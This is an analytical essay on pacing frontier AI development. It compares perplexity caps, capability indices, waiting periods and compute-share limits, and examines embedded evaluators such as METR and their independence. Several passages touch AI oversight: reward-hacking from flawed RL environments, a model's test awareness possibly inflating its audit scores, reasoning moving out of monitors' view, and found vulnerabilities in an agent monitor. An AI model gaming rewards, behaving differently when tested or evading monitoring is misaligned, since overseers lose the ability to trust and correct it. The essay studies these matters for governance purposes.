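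On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, measured the gap between the company's best public model and its strongest internal one. He used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and the internal model 186.3, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the charts. That gap of 6.9 points is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only on 9 November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

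A limit on training runs would act before a dangerous model exists, but someone has to decide in advance which runs to forbid. A limit on internal use would apply after training, when the company can test the model, though outsiders can't see whether the company complies. A limit on using AI to build AI would directly target recursive self-improvement. Its boundary is hard to draw, because an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code is already using AI to build AI.

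### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes two principles for restraining it, both quoted in Downes's (2026) commentary of the same title. The first calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require a company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

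The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. They now do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A usable test could require a company to prompt a model to misbehave in a thousand ways and let the company go on only if its monitors catch, say, 999 of them. OpenAI has not proposed such a pass mark. Constantin points out that the statement also doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what the consequence would be for breaking the rules.

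Downes considers the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is slightly unfair, since a company could fail a monitorability test and have to stop. But without a numerical threshold or an enforcer, each company would decide whether it had failed, and it could easily explain a change of mind because the limit is supposed to evolve.

### Perplexity

For measuring progress, OpenAI recommends perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarizes how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

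perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)).

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. Their product is 1/512. The cube root of that, 1/8, is their geometric mean, and the perplexity is its inverse, 8. On average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is ln 8, or about 2.08. Pretraining loss is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning.

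OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), eight days before the statement. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Understanding a proof, for example, helps a model predict its last line. Perplexity can also keep falling after models get nearly everything right on ordinary tests and those tests stop being informative. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a sharp drop may warn of abilities for which nobody has yet written a test.

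Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity "a natural metric to track".

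The OpenAI figures also show that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. As Mowshowitz notes, GPT-5.2's loss was little different from GPT-4's, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI's pretraining has begun to improve quickly again only since GPT-5.3.

### Why two companies' scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes a model's perplexity even if its predictions are equally good. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole passage. One divides it into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. The other has a larger vocabulary and needs only 80 tokens, so it averages the same total loss over fewer tokens, and its perplexity is 8^(100/80), or about 13.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

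It would not correct for differences in the text used for testing. Computer code is full of repeated patterns, so it is easier to predict than conversation, and a model that saw the test passage in training can score well from memory. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Fable 5.2. The two models are only three points apart on Anthropic's capability index, though the losses alone would suggest that Fable is vastly better. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal code, which outsiders don't have.

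Even comparisons within one company need care. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI concedes that the graph is based on a small amount of unseen text.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble one dataset for testing every frontier company. That seems right about assembling the text, but the third party would also need to keep it secret from the companies and use it to test raw pretrained models, which the companies do not normally let outsiders use.

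### Kaplan's reply of 4 December

Kaplan praised Pachocki for publishing the figures and responded with Anthropic's. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
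| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

**A cap based on loss misses gains from reinforcement learning.** Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, but the later model's capability score was more than ten points higher. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but their capability scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, and scored only 137. A rule against losses below 0.89 would therefore have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. METR found in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling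 roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in its capability scores, so a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, he found that capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same is true of closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow it less because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap left free. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed models.

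**Pretraining loss is easy to game.** A company under a cap needs its loss to look high, and Kaplan thinks it could make it look high without making the finished model worse. It could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) near the end of training, train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. None of this requires lying. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss and employees don't use it, so a bad score does the company almost no harm.

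In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that. Subtler changes are harder to judge, because a company might have honest reasons to adopt a new training objective or a new way of dividing text into tokens.

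Kaplan thinks a composite capability index is harder for a company to push down, because it must either make its product worse or misreport the result, which an auditor could catch. The argument works best for models on sale, because making an internal model worse doesn't affect customers. An internal model's score also depends on how hard the company tries when testing it. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one, so the two companies' results are not fully comparable.

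**Freezing pretraining pushes companies towards reinforcement learning.** They could take smaller, cheaper base models and train them much harder by trial and reward. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into this later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Kaplan considers heavier reinforcement learning more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one awards points can teach a model to chase the score by any means available. He links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

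Kaplan's evidence that stronger base models behave better comes from four models post-trained in the same batch. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Scores fell as the models got stronger, as his argument predicts, but Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary.

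OpenAI worries about pretraining in particular because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts the finding and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that the models used as monitors will get stronger too, and that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is, on balance, the greater risk. Nobody has shown that monitors keep up, so this part of the disagreement is unresolved.

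Larsen and colleagues also object that, under most limits, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that companies weren't allowed to use. If the cap ended, or if one company broke it, these unused discoveries could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because the delay is worth something and others could improve the rule later. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research.

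### The speed limit in Amodei's November essay

A waiting period avoids the need to set a maximum level of capability. In November, Amodei proposed one among five principles for federal law. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow longer.

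In Anthropic's version, the company must wait 14 days after training ends before using a new model in research aimed at making future models more capable. The commitment, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During the wait, the model may be used for safety and security work and, as far as the quoted wording goes, for anything else that isn't capabilities research. The company can use its older models for any purpose.

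When the clock starts is open to interpretation because companies can keep training a model in small steps for months. Anthropic could declare a model finished, let the 14 days run and then train it further. The quoted commitment doesn't settle whether the clock would then start again. It also doesn't mention unfinished models, which may already be better than anything else the company has. It is also unclear what would count as "significantly" more capable under the proposed law. Anthropic's internal August model scored 1.2 points above Fable 5.1, and a company could divide one large advance into several small ones of that size.

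The more often a company produces a new model, the more a given wait slows it. If work on the next model stopped completely during a wait of w days, a development cycle of c days would become c + w days, and the rate of progress would fall by a fraction w/(c + w).

| Normal cycle | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% slower | 25% slower | 33% slower |
| 90 days | 13% slower | 40% slower | 50% slower |
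| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

A fixed wait therefore slows progress proportionally more as cycles shorten. This is presumably why Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

But the company can keep working during the wait. Suppose the previous model does 80 per cent as much research per day as the new one. In a 60-day wait, it does 48 days' worth of the new model's work, so the wait adds only 12 days. A 90-day cycle then takes 102 days, which makes progress about 12 per cent slower, rather than the 40 per cent it would be if work stopped. If the cycle is 30 days, the previous model could finish the work on the new model's successor in under 38 days, before the company was allowed to use the new model.

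*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found something similar by putting the rule into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Any such model is speculative, but the reason for the small effect doesn't depend on its details. Research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. On this estimate, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year.

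Häggström, who wants development to stop, criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, even if all capabilities research stopped during each one.

### Other things a limit could count

Existing laws mostly base their thresholds on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their frontier rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Early in 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of pretraining would weaken as companies found other ways to improve capability. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less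 than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above that figure. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

A composite index tracks what finished models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) presents the method behind the Epoch index, which uses overlaps between many sets of test results to place models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the index.

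Task-length measures rate a model by the longest job it can complete, where a job's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR's measure was already near its upper limit in the spring. Anthropic's June essay quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

None of these scales has a true unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 per cent acceleration on Epoch's own index in April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's task lengths that October. An agreement to halve the rate of progress would mean something different on each scale.

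| Measure | What it tracks | Who holds the data | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used in a training run | The company; partly its cloud supplier | Split a run in two, or find methods that need less |
| Composite capability index | Results on many tests | Anyone, for public models; the company, for internal ones | Test a weaker configuration, or choose tests that show little progress |
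| Task length | The longest jobs a model can finish | METR or another tester with access, and the company | Give the model poor tools or too little time |
| Speed of AI research | How much faster a company improves its models | The company, almost entirely | Leave out projects, or credit people with the AI's work |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities research | How much effort goes into stronger models | The company, with an auditor | Label capabilities research as safety work or customer service |

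The speed of AI research comes closest to what worries Amodei, but it is also the hardest to see from outside. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate it in November. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that how much of model development AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

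In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the computing power that goes into capabilities research rather than the results of that research. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and each company would then shift some of it from capabilities research to safety work or to serving customers. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration by a year. This is a much longer delay than the waiting period would achieve, because the cap reduces research every day, not just for a few weeks after each new model.

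### Who takes the readings

OpenAI proposed perplexity as the measure and measured it itself, using its own text and raw models that outsiders cannot run. Anthropic based its objection on misalignment scores from its own audits and a capability index that it calculates mostly from its own tests. Epoch AI's public index is more independent, although Google DeepMind funded the work behind the index's method. But Epoch can score only the models it has access to, and the largest advances now happen first in models that the companies keep internal.

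Both companies gave away commercially useful information, and nothing suggests that either set of figures is false. The choice of measure still matters to them commercially, because a company that is unusually good at reinforcement learning would lose little from a cap on perplexity, while one with a breakthrough in pretraining would lose a great deal. Each company knows its own strengths, but a government negotiating with it may not.

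The reasonable third party that Larsen and colleagues require would reduce this advantage only if it could take its own measurements. It would have to read the training code and data, test the raw models on text the companies hadn't seen, and confirm that the companies had submitted every model.

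## Inspectors inside the companies

An evaluator would have to work inside a company to test its raw models and read its training records. The industry's answer is to embed evaluators and give them a desk and a company laptop. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, so his plan needs evaluators who can contradict the companies they work in.

### The terms at Anthropic

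Anthropic chose its own evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard, since it set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

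METR fits better. It takes no payment from Anthropic, only free use of the models for its work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Donors fund METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If Anthropic ended the relationship, METR would lose no revenue, but it would lose its access, without which an evaluator has little to offer.

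Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems nearly as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they may publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

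These terms are less restrictive than METR's previous ones. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, which METR then approved. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but did neither. By November, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it. This is real progress in about ten weeks, but it was all at Anthropic's discretion.

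If METR finds that Anthropic has broken a commitment, it can publish that finding. Amodei's description of the job includes no power for an evaluator to stop a training run or impose a fine. A private arrangement between two organisations also gives rivals no right to be told about a breach. In a pacing agreement, rivals would need to know quickly, because their response is the main penalty for a breach.

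OpenAI has matched part of this. At its request, METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and published a detailed report in late August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Both investigations had an end date, whereas Altman had promised continuing access. As far as is publicly known, neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has taken in a resident team. Companies that signed the White House accord on superintelligence pledged only to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

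### Eleven weeks of METR's work

The fullest test of the idea so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not try the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to.

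The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. This result is respectable for research but would be hopeless for enforcing a limit, because if Anthropic had promised to keep to its old pace, the same data could fit a company almost in compliance or one going at nearly three times the promised pace.

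METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic's rate of improvement rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without that help Anthropic would be improving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so an inspector who could only count chips would have missed the acceleration.

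*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR described its access as unprecedented and that METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence. Readers can't settle those disagreements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

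The reason for the redactions is sound, since a company that wants the field to slow down shouldn't publish instructions for going faster. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, and Anthropic could have done that while showing the full file to a second evaluator bound to secrecy. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

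METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew that part before METR had reached a conclusion. Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap the share going to capabilities research depends on an auditor doing this check. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, such as a lack of staff time, but an evaluator can't guarantee that it will finish a check if the company can cancel it.

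### The correction to Anthropic's August report

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

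METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote its finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

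Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether a company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It therefore accepted that the threshold applied without accepting METR's point about July. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but legal concerns about misleading investors before a share sale may also have played a part.

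This is the best evidence that embedded evaluation can work. An outsider read what a company had written privately, found the public version too reassuring and was able to report that. METR had also been critical before it was embedded at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, although METR agreed with the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

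The November correction rested largely on Anthropic's candour, however, because the company had written down its doubts and handed them over. METR's success shows that an evaluator can catch a public summary that is more optimistic than the company's private records. A company bent on breaking an agreement would keep its private records optimistic too, and would decline awkward requests, as Anthropic was allowed to do under its terms. Nobody has yet tested an evaluator against a company that behaves like this.

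The correction was also slow. METR published it 113 days, or nearly four months, after the date of the models it concerned. In the earlier repeated-game example, once progress had doubled in speed, rivals had to discover cheating within three months for the threat of retaliation to work. A permanent team should be faster than one that arrived in mid-August and had to learn its way around, but nobody has shown that it would be fast enough.

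### OpenAI's dismissals and what staff can tell an evaluator

An evaluator with six people can't read everything, so it relies on employees to explain the data and tell it where to look. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

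The researchers denied leaking anything or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni's work on keeping AI systems monitorable involved other companies. The three wrote in a joint letter that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for a different reason, which was that she had opened an executive's email using access it had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked.

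OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

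OpenAI may well be right about what happened. Companies need to control secrets, and an employee who works on safety can still mishandle them. But a colleague deciding in October whether to show METR an awkward chart could not tell which conversations had ended Korbak's career at OpenAI, so the cautious choice was to say less. If OpenAI wanted staff to keep talking to evaluators, it could have described the prohibited conduct in general terms without revealing any secret. Forlini reports that the researchers also feared OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or narrow outside auditors' access.

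The law gives such employees limited protection. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private nonprofit like METR, so unless the law changes, the employer decides how freely an employee can speak to an evaluator.

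METR faces a milder version of this pressure. It noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a member of the assessment team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### What happened when plants in Gujarat stopped choosing their auditors

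Most evidence about friendly auditors is anecdotal, but the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Some auditors charged less than proper measurements would have cost.

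The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. Under these rules:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- independent engineers revisited some plants soon afterwards and repeated the readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

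The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors, whose readings for particles in chimney smoke clustered just below the legal limit. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit, when the true share was 59 per cent. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the change did not depend on finding more honest people.

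Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk because the regulator reserved heavy penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. The experiment introduced the changes together, so its results don't show exactly how much each contributed.

The lesson about choice also applies to AI. Anthropic selects its evaluators and decides whether to keep them, and a company that prefers lenient evaluators can choose them. The lesson about fees matters less for METR, which charges none, but it would apply to a consulting firm hoping for other work from the same client. The lesson about repeat measurements applies best. A second team could take METR's unredacted data, redo the calculation and report only whether it got a similar answer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has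 likewise argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Random assignment is harder when there are about five companies and few organisations competent to assess them. Each evaluator would soon have worked at every company, taking knowledge of each one's secrets to its rivals. AI evaluators also have no legal limit to compare their results with, and no measurement as simple as the reading an engineer in Gujarat could get by putting a probe in a chimney. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to produce and publish evidence first, partly because outsiders could then recognise an overly friendly evaluator. Anthropic's redactions remove much of that protection.

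The August report's statement "Not yet by a factor of 2", with one internal indicator at 1.97, looks a little like those readings just under the limit. But this is a single case, and the statement came from the company, not its auditor. METR, which had no fee to lose, objected to it.

### What a bank examiner has that METR lacks

Amodei cites bank supervisors as the precedent for embedded evaluators. Government examiners work on the premises of large American banks for years at a time. The table compares their position with METR's at Anthropic and with that of the auditors in Gujarat under the new rules.

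| | METR at Anthropic | Gujarat auditor, new rules | Resident bank examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | Anthropic | Chance | The supervising agency |
| Who pays | METR's donors | A central pool | The agency, partly from fees it charges banks |
| What the inspector may see | What Anthropic agrees to show | What the audit rules require | All the bank's affairs |
| Who reads the findings | The public, after redactions | The regulator | The agency and the bank |
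| What can follow a breach | Bad publicity | Fines or closure | Orders, fines, removal of executives |

A national bank's examiner can question its officers under oath and obtain documents without negotiating for them. The bank can't make the examiner leave or end an inquiry midway. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The main reason given, which is correct, is that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

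Bank examiners publish almost nothing about individual banks, far less than METR has published about Anthropic. Depositors can tolerate this secrecy because the agency can act on what its examiners find. METR can speak publicly but has no such power, so each redaction weakens its oversight more than it would weaken an examiner's.

Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff. But in 2012, JPMorgan Chase's main supervisor had about 65 examiners at the bank, or one for every 4,000 of its roughly 260,000 employees. Even if Anthropic had 10,000 employees, METR's six would be a higher ratio. The bank's examiners also did not prevent the "London Whale" losses of at least $6.2 billion on derivatives trades that year. A Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of some of its reports, and that examiners had not pursued missing data or repeated breaches of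 the bank's own risk limits.

Examiners who work inside a bank for years may also come to share its views. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision, and he found its staff too deferential to the institutions they supervised. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner posted to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit. The public can still hear in her recordings how gently some supervisors discussed confronting the bank.

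METR may be more exposed to this than a bank agency. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Federal law bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a job at that bank for a year after leaving the agency, but no such rule covered the METR employee who received Anthropic's offer.

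Examination still does some good. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that when one supervisor of American savings banks lost much of its staff through an office move in 1983, the institutions it oversaw began taking more risk than similar ones elsewhere. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state supervisors who took turns examining the same banks on a fixed timetable, and found that the federal supervisors consistently gave worse ratings. The state agencies were closer to the local economy and, in some cases, more dependent on the banks' fees. A bank's rating depended partly on who inspected it, which is a good argument for sending more than one inspector.

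### Conditions for an independent evaluator

Someone other than the company has to choose the evaluator and decide when it leaves. A body representing all the parties to a pacing agreement could do this, funded by a levy on every member. If there are too few evaluators for random assignment, the body could at least rotate them and send a second team to repeat part of each assessment. Evaluators would agree not to work for a company they had recently assessed.

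Inspectors must have access to what a cheating company would hide, such as unreleased models, the allocation of computing power and the list of training runs. A company may sometimes need to refuse a request, for example to protect a customer's data. Each refusal should go on a public list, and dropping an agreed inquiry should count as a refusal.

Redactions need to be open to appeal. The company could remove a passage from the public version, but another evaluator or a government office would read the original and state whether it supports the published conclusion. Whoever held these files would have to guard them well. METR reported two security incidents of its own this year, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

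Employees need a written rule, set in advance, that lets them answer an evaluator's questions and share internal documents with the evaluator. They also need a way to appeal a dismissal to someone outside the company. A finding of breach has to go to every party within a fixed number of days, and to someone who can order the company to stop.

Companies could grant nearly all of this by contract, for a fixed term they could not cut short. Anthropic has the leverage to go first because it has already given METR more than any rival has. The power to order a stop is harder to create by contract, because a company can break the contract and pay the damages. In November, Amodei proposed principles for federal law that included embedded evaluators. If a law required companies to admit evaluators but let each company pick its own, the evaluators would be in roughly the same position as Gujarat's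 auditors before the experiment.

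## Checking computing hardware from outside

Most of what METR learned about Anthropic came from files that Anthropic agreed to open. A company has less control over the evidence its hardware leaves. A large training run can fill a building for months, so it is harder to hide than code or data, which fit on a disk. To train a frontier model, a company has to buy, house and power chips, and chip sellers, neighbours and electricity companies each see part of that.

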